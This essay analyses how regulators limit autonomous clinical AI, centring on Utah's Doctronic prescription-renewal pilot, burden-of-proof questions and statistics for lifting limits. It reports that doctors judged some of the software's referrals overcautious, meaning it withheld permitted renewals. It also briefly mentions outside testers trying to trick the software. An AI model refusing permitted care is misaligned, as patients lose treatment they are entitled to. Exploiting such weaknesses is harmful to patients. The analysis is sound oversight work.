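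Abu Dhabi's health department released a framework in October 2026 for AI that performs clinical tasks directly. *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the framework creates a route to authorisation and requires physician oversight, clear accountability and referral pathways. Complex cases must go to a physician immediately. This suggests that the software handles simple cases while physicians supervise, which would put a human "on the loop". The referral rule works only if a person or the software recognises that a case is complex. In the asthma test case, ChatGPT Health identified the rising carbon dioxide but did not treat it as an emergency.

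China's rule is much blunter. National regulations for online medical care, issued on a trial basis in 2022, forbid AI to replace doctors in diagnosis or treatment. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and nobody may use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The ban covers skin cream as well as chemotherapy, so it is based on who should prescribe rather than how bad an error would be. It may even forbid software to draft a prescription for a doctor to sign, which is much less risky. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, and it stops online pharmacies from using chatbots to sell drugs. But it makes no exception for a program that has been shown to prescribe one low-risk drug well.

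### Should a state license an AI company as a provider?

The most permissive proposal is a model bill for American states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It would let states license companies as a new kind of health care provider that delivers care through AI. At the highest level, a company's software could diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, which did not pass. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among state legislators, has also posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate.

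The Cicero Institute argues that people will use AI for their health whatever legislatures do, so the choice is between regulated and unregulated use. It counts long waits and rural hospital closures as current harms, and notes that nurse practitioners and telemedicine became accepted through supervised practice. It also suspects that doctors oppose autonomous AI partly to protect their incomes.

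The argument about waiting is good, and restrictive laws tend not to account for it. The argument from inevitability is weaker, because people can keep using free chatbots after a state licenses a better service. The bill's definitions may partly address this weakness, since they could require a licence for a chatbot that people rely on in emergencies.

The bill sorts AI by what it does (inform, advise, act under supervision or act alone) and by whether the care is preventive, for a chronic or non-critical condition, or for a critical or time-sensitive one. Whether software needs a licence depends partly on severity. Some software that advises on critical conditions needs one, but software that advises on chronic conditions does not. The bill puts no combination off limits, so a company could get a licence for software that treats critical patients without supervision.

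The only firm limit on treatment is that AI may not prescribe controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. This guards against patients who might deceive a program to get opioids, but it leaves out other drugs for which a prescribing error could be dangerous, such as warfarin and most chemotherapy drugs. In a letter about Utah's pilot, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that even renewing a prescription can require judgement about side effects, overdue tests and new interactions.

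A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. To get a full one, it would have to satisfy the state that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same specialty. The state could restrict provisional services to certain counties or a maximum number of patients, which sensibly limits how many patients the same fault could harm. These limits would not apply to patients who have a severe or terminal illness, or who live in areas short of clinicians, if they consent and a doctor refers them or confirms that they qualify. Those patients may gain the most from the service, but mistakes are also hardest to put right for them because they are very ill or have no clinician nearby.

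The harshest criticism concerns the burden of proof. If the state missed its 90-day deadline, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence on its own sworn statement. A general rule that significantly restricted what licensed AI may do, however, would need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and the support of two thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six votes. Four seats are for experts in fields such as health technology and AI, who could together block a restriction that every clinician on the board supported.

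When severe errors are rare, whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose. Suppose a regulator suspects that AI should not act alone in starting patients on warfarin. The software seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and doctors one in 2,000, but nobody knows this yet. In a study with 3,000 patients in each group, the expected number of serious harms would be three with the software and one or two with doctors, a difference that chance could easily produce. Under the Cicero bill, the regulator would probably lack the evidence to forbid the use. If the company instead had to prove that its software was as safe as doctors, it would lack the evidence too.

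It would be more reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on what care patients would otherwise get. Patients lose little if the company has to prove its case first when a doctor can start the warfarin tomorrow. But if nobody can start it for two months, a clot may form in the meantime, and there is more reason to make the regulator justify the delay.

Patients would also have weaker remedies than under Utah's draft. The bill allows a state to cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. It gives $3 million in total as an example of adequate insurance. If one fault seriously harmed 100 patients, that would be $30,000 each, although the bill requires coverage to reflect the number of patients.

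### What the doctors' organisations want

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, published its own framework on October 13, 2026, based on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework covers four questions about what an AI agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

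The framework also uses the word "licensure", but Nonalgorithmic notes that a footnote defines it as permission for an AI system to work in a specified clinical role, not a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. A separate brief on liability would divide responsibility by authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they design, hospitals for how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA's June policies had already called for standards of evidence and explainability in its work on decision-support software.

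Authorising AI for specific functions fits the idea that limits should apply to uses. A company with good evidence on blood pressure tablets would get permission for those, but would have to start again for antidepressants. The Cicero bill is closer to this approach than its use of the word "providers" suggests, because it limits a company to uses for which its model has been validated. Both proposals would judge AI by its performance, and they differ more on whether evidence should come before permission, who can impose a limit, and who pays when something goes wrong.

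Nonalgorithmic's main objection to licensing companies is about who answers for decisions. A licensed doctor can explain a decision, and a board can examine and discipline that doctor. Under the Cicero bill, a company would hold the licence, software would make the decision, and the physician whom the company names as medical director would not automatically be liable. The state could still fine the company or revoke its licence. That may be enough accountability for an eye test but not for a decision to detain someone, and the bill does not distinguish between the two.

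The Cicero Institute has reason to be suspicious of a doctors' association that wants to help decide when software may replace doctors. But the institute's own bill serves the industry by capping damages, hindering new restrictions and helping AI companies get paid. Neither side's motives are evidence about whether patients would be safer.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, joined the dispute in December. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the federation wants stricter oversight of AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The federation can only make recommendations, so its proposals will matter to companies if state boards adopt them.

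### Comparing the limits

The table gives each rule's status in December 2026 and the main reason for its line.

| Rule | Status | What AI may not do alone | What the line rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | In force | Make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations or approve treatment plans | Human oversight, and who should provide therapy |
| California insurer law (SB 1120) | In force | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Severity and answerability |
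| EU data protection law, Article 22 | In force | Make decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Answerability |
| China's rules for online care | In force, on a trial basis | Replace the doctor or generate prescriptions | Who should prescribe |
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Operate without people who can override and stop it | Human oversight |
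| Abu Dhabi framework | Released in October 2026 | Operate without physician oversight or handle complex cases | Human oversight |
| California SB 903 | Vetoed | Make therapeutic decisions, or carry out triage or screening | Human oversight and severity |
| Utah draft bill | Draft for 2027 | Act before a clinician's review, outside a sandbox | Human oversight |
| PATIENT AI Act | Discussion draft | No new limit; Medicare would test paying for it | Access to care |
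| FDA paper on generative AI | Discussion paper | No limit yet | Undecided |
| Cicero model bill | Not enacted | Prescribe controlled substances, or act without a licence | Access to care, and performance against clinicians |
| AMA framework | Professional opinion | Perform a clinical function without evidence for it | Evidence of performance |

Human oversight is the most common basis for these limits, but the rules differ considerably on what counts as oversight. In Utah, a clinician would have to judge the specific output before it reached the patient. In the EU, it can be enough for a trained person to be able to step in. The same program could therefore count as supervised in the EU and autonomous in Utah. Few of the rules require anyone to measure whether supervisors catch errors.

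None of the limits in the table depends on whether an action can be undone. The Cicero bill mentions irreversible harm in its definition of a critical condition, but that definition determines who needs a licence. Lawmakers have mostly set limits by profession and setting, perhaps because those already have licensing boards and lobbyists. As a result, Illinois has a special law against a chatbot that counsels a student about exam stress, but no equivalent for software that sets chemotherapy doses. The FDA and prescribing laws still restrict the chemotherapy software, but a state that loosened its prescribing law would need to consider irreversibility itself.

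The decisions with the strongest case for a standing ban on AI acting alone also get little attention. No rule in the table singles out withdrawing life support or detaining a psychiatric patient. Doctors, families and courts make those decisions under laws written before there was any reason to specify a human decision-maker. Article 22 might cover detention in Europe, but a national law could authorise an exception.

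Fairness hardly affects the limits that lawmakers and professional bodies have set. Under the EU AI Act, hospitals must ensure that the data they feed into a high-risk system are representative, and the Cicero bill says that benchmarks may include results for subgroups. Neither would stop a system from acting alone on a group of patients it had not been tested on.

The restrictive rules also rarely depend on how long patients would wait to see a person. Cassidy's draft and the Cicero bill address waiting times, but they mainly loosen limits. Illinois applies the same rule to a client who can see a therapist tomorrow and to one who must wait four months.

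## How should a limit be lifted or restored as evidence changes?

The Illinois therapy law doesn't specify any evidence that would lift its limits. For prescription renewals, Utah instead waived its rules for one company, Doctronic, and planned to reduce doctors' involvement in stages as evidence came in. A staged plan suits only a provisional no-go zone, because no safety data would lift a standing one.

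### The terms of the Utah pilot

In Utah, Doctronic's AI software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a doctor.

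The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. It permits 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes two drugs for which doctors normally order regular blood tests: levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

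Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some published accounts differ from these terms. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two. The first difference is important. Reviewing 250 renewals in each of the nine listed classes would take 2,250 reviews, 250 of them for drugs that prevent clots. Under the signed terms, the first 250 patients might include only a handful who take such a drug.

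The pilot is known for autonomous prescribing, but in August 2026, seven months after launch, it was still in phase one and doctors were approving every renewal, which is A2 on the scale from A0 to A4. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. If the pilot is still running in December 2026, it is on that extension, which would end by October 2027.

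Utah's decisions matter more because nobody else is likely to step in. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't let AI handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### What do the first results show?

In May the state published results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 66 (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the 72. Doctors agreed with about 19 of the 28 referrals and thought the other nine were overcautious.

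This is decent evidence that the software doesn't often make glaring mistakes and tends to refer patients in uncertain cases. The disagreements are also useful because they show what information doctors miss most.

The 97% is much less informative than it looks, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore raise the figure but never lower it. Suppose each doctor has an even chance of noticing that a renewal is unsafe. The first would approve half of the unsafe renewals, and the second would approve half of the rest. Since the measure counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it, 75% of the unsafe renewals would be counted as appropriate.

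The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, neither doctor would know there was a problem. The software also can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has a reason to want high agreement, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. A better test would use independent doctors who had the patient's full record and decided before seeing the software's answer.

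The results also suggest roughly what would change in phase three. For every 10,000 renewals that the software recommended, the first doctor would have held back about 900, and both doctors would have held back about 300. Reviewing 5% to 10% afterwards would find only 15 to 30 of those 300. Most of the 300 patients would probably come to no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported, about three months after launch, that Doctronic had rated none of its early disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed by them.

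### The critics and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Like Public Citizen, they argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement.

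The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the software had to show consistent safety before phase two, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, since stopping it would have removed little risk, but it did little to address the worry about later phases. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks, so "consistent safety" could mean 91% agreement or 99%.

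In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the software is safe to act on its own. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or treats disadvantaged groups worse. These are the right questions. But the college also holds that AI should support clinicians' decisions, not replace them, and it asks for "appropriate physician oversight" even once the evidence exists, so it is unclear whether any result would persuade it to accept autonomous renewals. If its objection is partly about who should prescribe, it should make that clear.

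Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March critique in *JAMA Health Forum* of the experiment's limited pre-launch evidence and lack of a plan for independent evaluation. Another concern was that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, which automatic renewals could reduce. Utah has since begun an independent review, and the agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician.

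In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed tighter limits. It wanted to remove flecainide, one of the two drugs that raised the death rate in the 1991 trial of heart attack survivors. Patients on three drugs that prevent clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

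The office did not require access to each patient's health records. It argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but the same document asks for laboratory results, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Its argument about access to care is better. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot might help most. The office chose instead to have Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, and to record why any declined.

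The proposed changes show that a pilot can be revised in response to criticism before the software acts alone. They also show that expert review can miss problems, because the state had asked clinicians to check the list before launch and flecainide stayed on it.

### How many harm-free cases are enough?

Suppose a pilot finishes with no serious harm to anyone. How safe is the software? If each renewal has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is

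(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true rate of harm is about 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is 5%. After n cases without harm, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

| Renewals without serious harm | Rate of serious harm this rules out |
|---|---|
| 250 (the length of phase one) | Above 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | Above 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
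| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the earlier example of 100,000 renewals, the software's dangerous approvals would have seriously harmed ten people if no doctor had checked them. But if the first 1,250 patients had one renewal each and none came to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 240 per 100,000. To show that the rate is no higher than ten per 100,000, Doctronic would need 30,000 harm-free renewals. It would have had to process about 1,400 renewals a month from launch to reach that number by October 2027.

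Even these figures overstate what the pilot shows about safety. In phase one a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal, so the absence of harm reflects the doctor's work as well as the software's. Some harms also go unreported. If only half are reported, 30,000 renewals with no reported harm rule out only harm rates above one in 5,000. The rule also depends on future patients resembling past ones, and they may not if healthier people try the service first.

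A zero-harm test can also reject good software. If the true rate of serious harm were one in 30,000, a third of the target rate, the software would still have only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 renewals without causing any. A longer trial that allows for some bad luck would be fairer. One serious harm in about 47,500 renewals, or two in about 63,000, gives the same confidence as none in 30,000.

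Regulators could get an answer sooner by counting inappropriate approvals instead of serious harms. In the example, inappropriate approvals were ten times as common. Reviewing 3,000 approvals without finding an inappropriate one would rule out a rate above one in 1,000, provided the reviewers notice every inappropriate approval. If they catch only half, they would need to review 6,000.

### Parts of a sound process

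A regulator should decide what evidence it will require before the trial starts. Otherwise a company can present any result as a success, and opponents can always ask for more. The regulator should publish how many cases are needed, how many harms would be too many, and which alternative care the software has to match. In Utah this would mean setting the thresholds for phase two before anyone sees the results of phase one.

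Someone with no stake in the outcome should then choose the cases and measure the results. If evaluators matched patients' renewals to hospital admissions, they would not have to rely on patients to report harm. Utah launched further pilots with outside evaluators in October 2026, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

The evaluators also need separate results for different drugs and groups of patients. If 3% of renewals are for drugs that prevent clots, 30,000 harm-free renewals include only 900 for those drugs, which is only enough to rule out a harm rate above one in 300. A regulator could reasonably lift the limit for blood pressure tablets years before lifting it for drugs that prevent clots. The same applies to patients who don't speak English well, since they may misunderstand the software's questions.

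A staged release limits the damage from a shared fault only if the regulator caps the number of patients at each stage. Moving to the next stage should depend on the results of the current one, because reaching a cap of, say, 250 patients shows that people want the service but gives little evidence that it is safe.

After lifting the limit, the regulator needs a rule for restoring it. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and the acceptable rate of serious harm is one in 10,000. If a single serious harm triggered a suspension, the regulator would suspend the software in 63% of months even if it caused harm only at the acceptable rate. If the trigger were four serious harms in a month, these unnecessary suspensions would happen about once in four years. If a fault made serious harm five times as likely, the four-harm trigger would still have a 73% chance of detecting it in the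 first month.

Injuries can take weeks to discover, so the regulator should also watch for signs that appear sooner. If the software suddenly approves 85% of requests instead of 72%, something has changed, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Some events, such as renewing a drug that isn't on the list, should trigger a suspension the first time they happen.

The regulator could suspend the software's permission to act alone by requiring doctors to approve each renewal again, as in phase one. Switching the software off could leave patients without tablets. Requiring approval works only if the company still has enough doctors available, so keeping them on call should be a condition of letting the software act alone.

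Updates are the hardest part because a new version could have faults that the old one lacked. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that doctors thought it had been overcautious about. This might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate came from a version that referred those requests to a doctor. Under its agreement, Doctronic doesn't have to repeat phase one after a change.

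A quick first check is to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past requests. If their answers differ in 120 cases, doctors need to read only those. This wouldn't show whether the new version's questions to patients are worse, so it would still be sensible to return briefly to full review after a major update.

### Learner plates for AI

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended that the UK authorise healthcare AI in stages. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it proved safe enough for fuller authorisation. The commission is an independent advisory body set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the staged approach to L-plates,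 the signs that learner drivers in Britain display while a qualified driver supervises them.

The table compares Utah's terms with the British proposals, which HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes in more detail.

| Part of the process | Utah pilot | UK proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for moving on | Named measures, no pass marks | Safety and performance in real use |
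| Results by patient group | Planned for later | Health equity as part of safety |
| Staged release | 250 patients, then 1,000, then sampling | Early use with healthcare providers that can show they are ready |
| Monitoring | Monthly reports to the state | Throughout the product's working life, with safety information open to the public |
| Enforcement | The state may end the pilot at any time | Stronger powers, including fines |
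| Updates | No retest required | Rules for planning and authorising changes in advance |

The British proposals handle updates and public information better than Utah's signed agreement, but they are only recommendations, and the UK government has yet to respond to them. The value of the learner stage will depend on what a model must do to pass it.

The comparison with learner drivers fits Utah's first phase best, because a doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In phase two, the doctor reviews afterward, more like an instructor watching a recording of the drive, which would not count as meaningful review under Utah's own draft bill. The comparison also fails after the test, because a model, unlike a driver, can be updated and may then behave quite differently from the version that passed.

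The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed one way to handle software updates, a "pre-determined change control plan" in which the manufacturer proposes certain changes in advance and specifies how it will implement them (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting*, 2026). If every update reset the count of harm-free cases to zero, a company with 2,000 renewals a month and monthly updates could never rule out a rate of serious harm below one in 667. But if no update reset it, the count would soon include cases from versions no longer in use. With such a plan, a regulator could let the count continue through small planned changes and restart it after larger ones.

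Starting with well-prepared hospitals is sensible, but they probably have the most staff to notice a mistake, so their results may not hold in a clinic with one overworked doctor. Patients at that clinic might also have more to gain from the software, and they would get it last. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a British charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI safely.

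### Lifting a limit too early or too late

A regulator can lift a limit too early or keep it too long, and the renewal example shows how to compare these mistakes. With a three-week wait, review prevented five cases of serious harm and the delay caused ten, so keeping the limit harmed five more people than lifting it would have. If the software were ten times as dangerous as it seems, review would prevent 50 cases and the delay would still cause ten, so lifting the limit would harm 40 more people than keeping it. On these numbers, lifting the limit at once makes sense only if the chance that the software is that dangerous is below about 11%.

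The regulator could instead allow 2,000 renewals without prior review. The dangerous version would have only a 14% chance of completing them without serious harm, while the safer version would have an 82% chance. If the regulator initially put the chance that the software was dangerous at 11%, a harm-free result would reduce it to about 2%. That may justify a larger stage, even though 2,000 is far short of 30,000. Requiring 95% certainty is a convention, and a regulator can reasonably accept less where waiting does serious harm, but there is no hurry where a doctor can sign within a day.

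Companies push regulators to lift limits early because they earn money only when patients can use the product, and states compete to attract these companies. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as a national model, and the office that judges the results also approved the experiment. The department insists that its only interest in the outcome is finding the best policy. That may be true, but officials who have promoted a programme will find it harder to stop.

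Utah has already gone further, adding three pilots in October 2026 that cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Choosing a drug is harder than renewing one, because no clinician has yet decided that the patient should take it. The acne pilot also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Acne is a fairly safe place to start, though some acne drugs can harm a fetus. Still, Utah could have designed the new pilots better if it had first seen how Doctronic's software performed beyond phase one.

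Both Doctronic and the state cite an estimate that about 125,000 people die each year in the United States because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only a small part of these deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes people who can't afford their drugs. Many others forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

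Regulators also face pressure to keep limits too long. If a patient bleeds to death after an AI renews a prescription, the decision will be on record and may lead to a lawsuit, whereas few people will blame the regulator for a stroke in a patient who ran out of blood pressure tablets. Doctors' organisations also have a financial reason to find the evidence insufficient. Alastair Denniston, who chairs the British commission, points out in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people don't seek "absolute safety" in ordinary life.

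Every provisional no-go zone should therefore have a review date, so that it doesn't last just because nobody looks at it again. At the review, the regulator should compare the number of people the software harmed with the number who were harmed while waiting for a doctor. Utah plans to measure delays and missed medication, but it has scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. So when the state decides whether to begin phase two, it may know a fair amount about the software's mistakes but very little about what patients lose by waiting.
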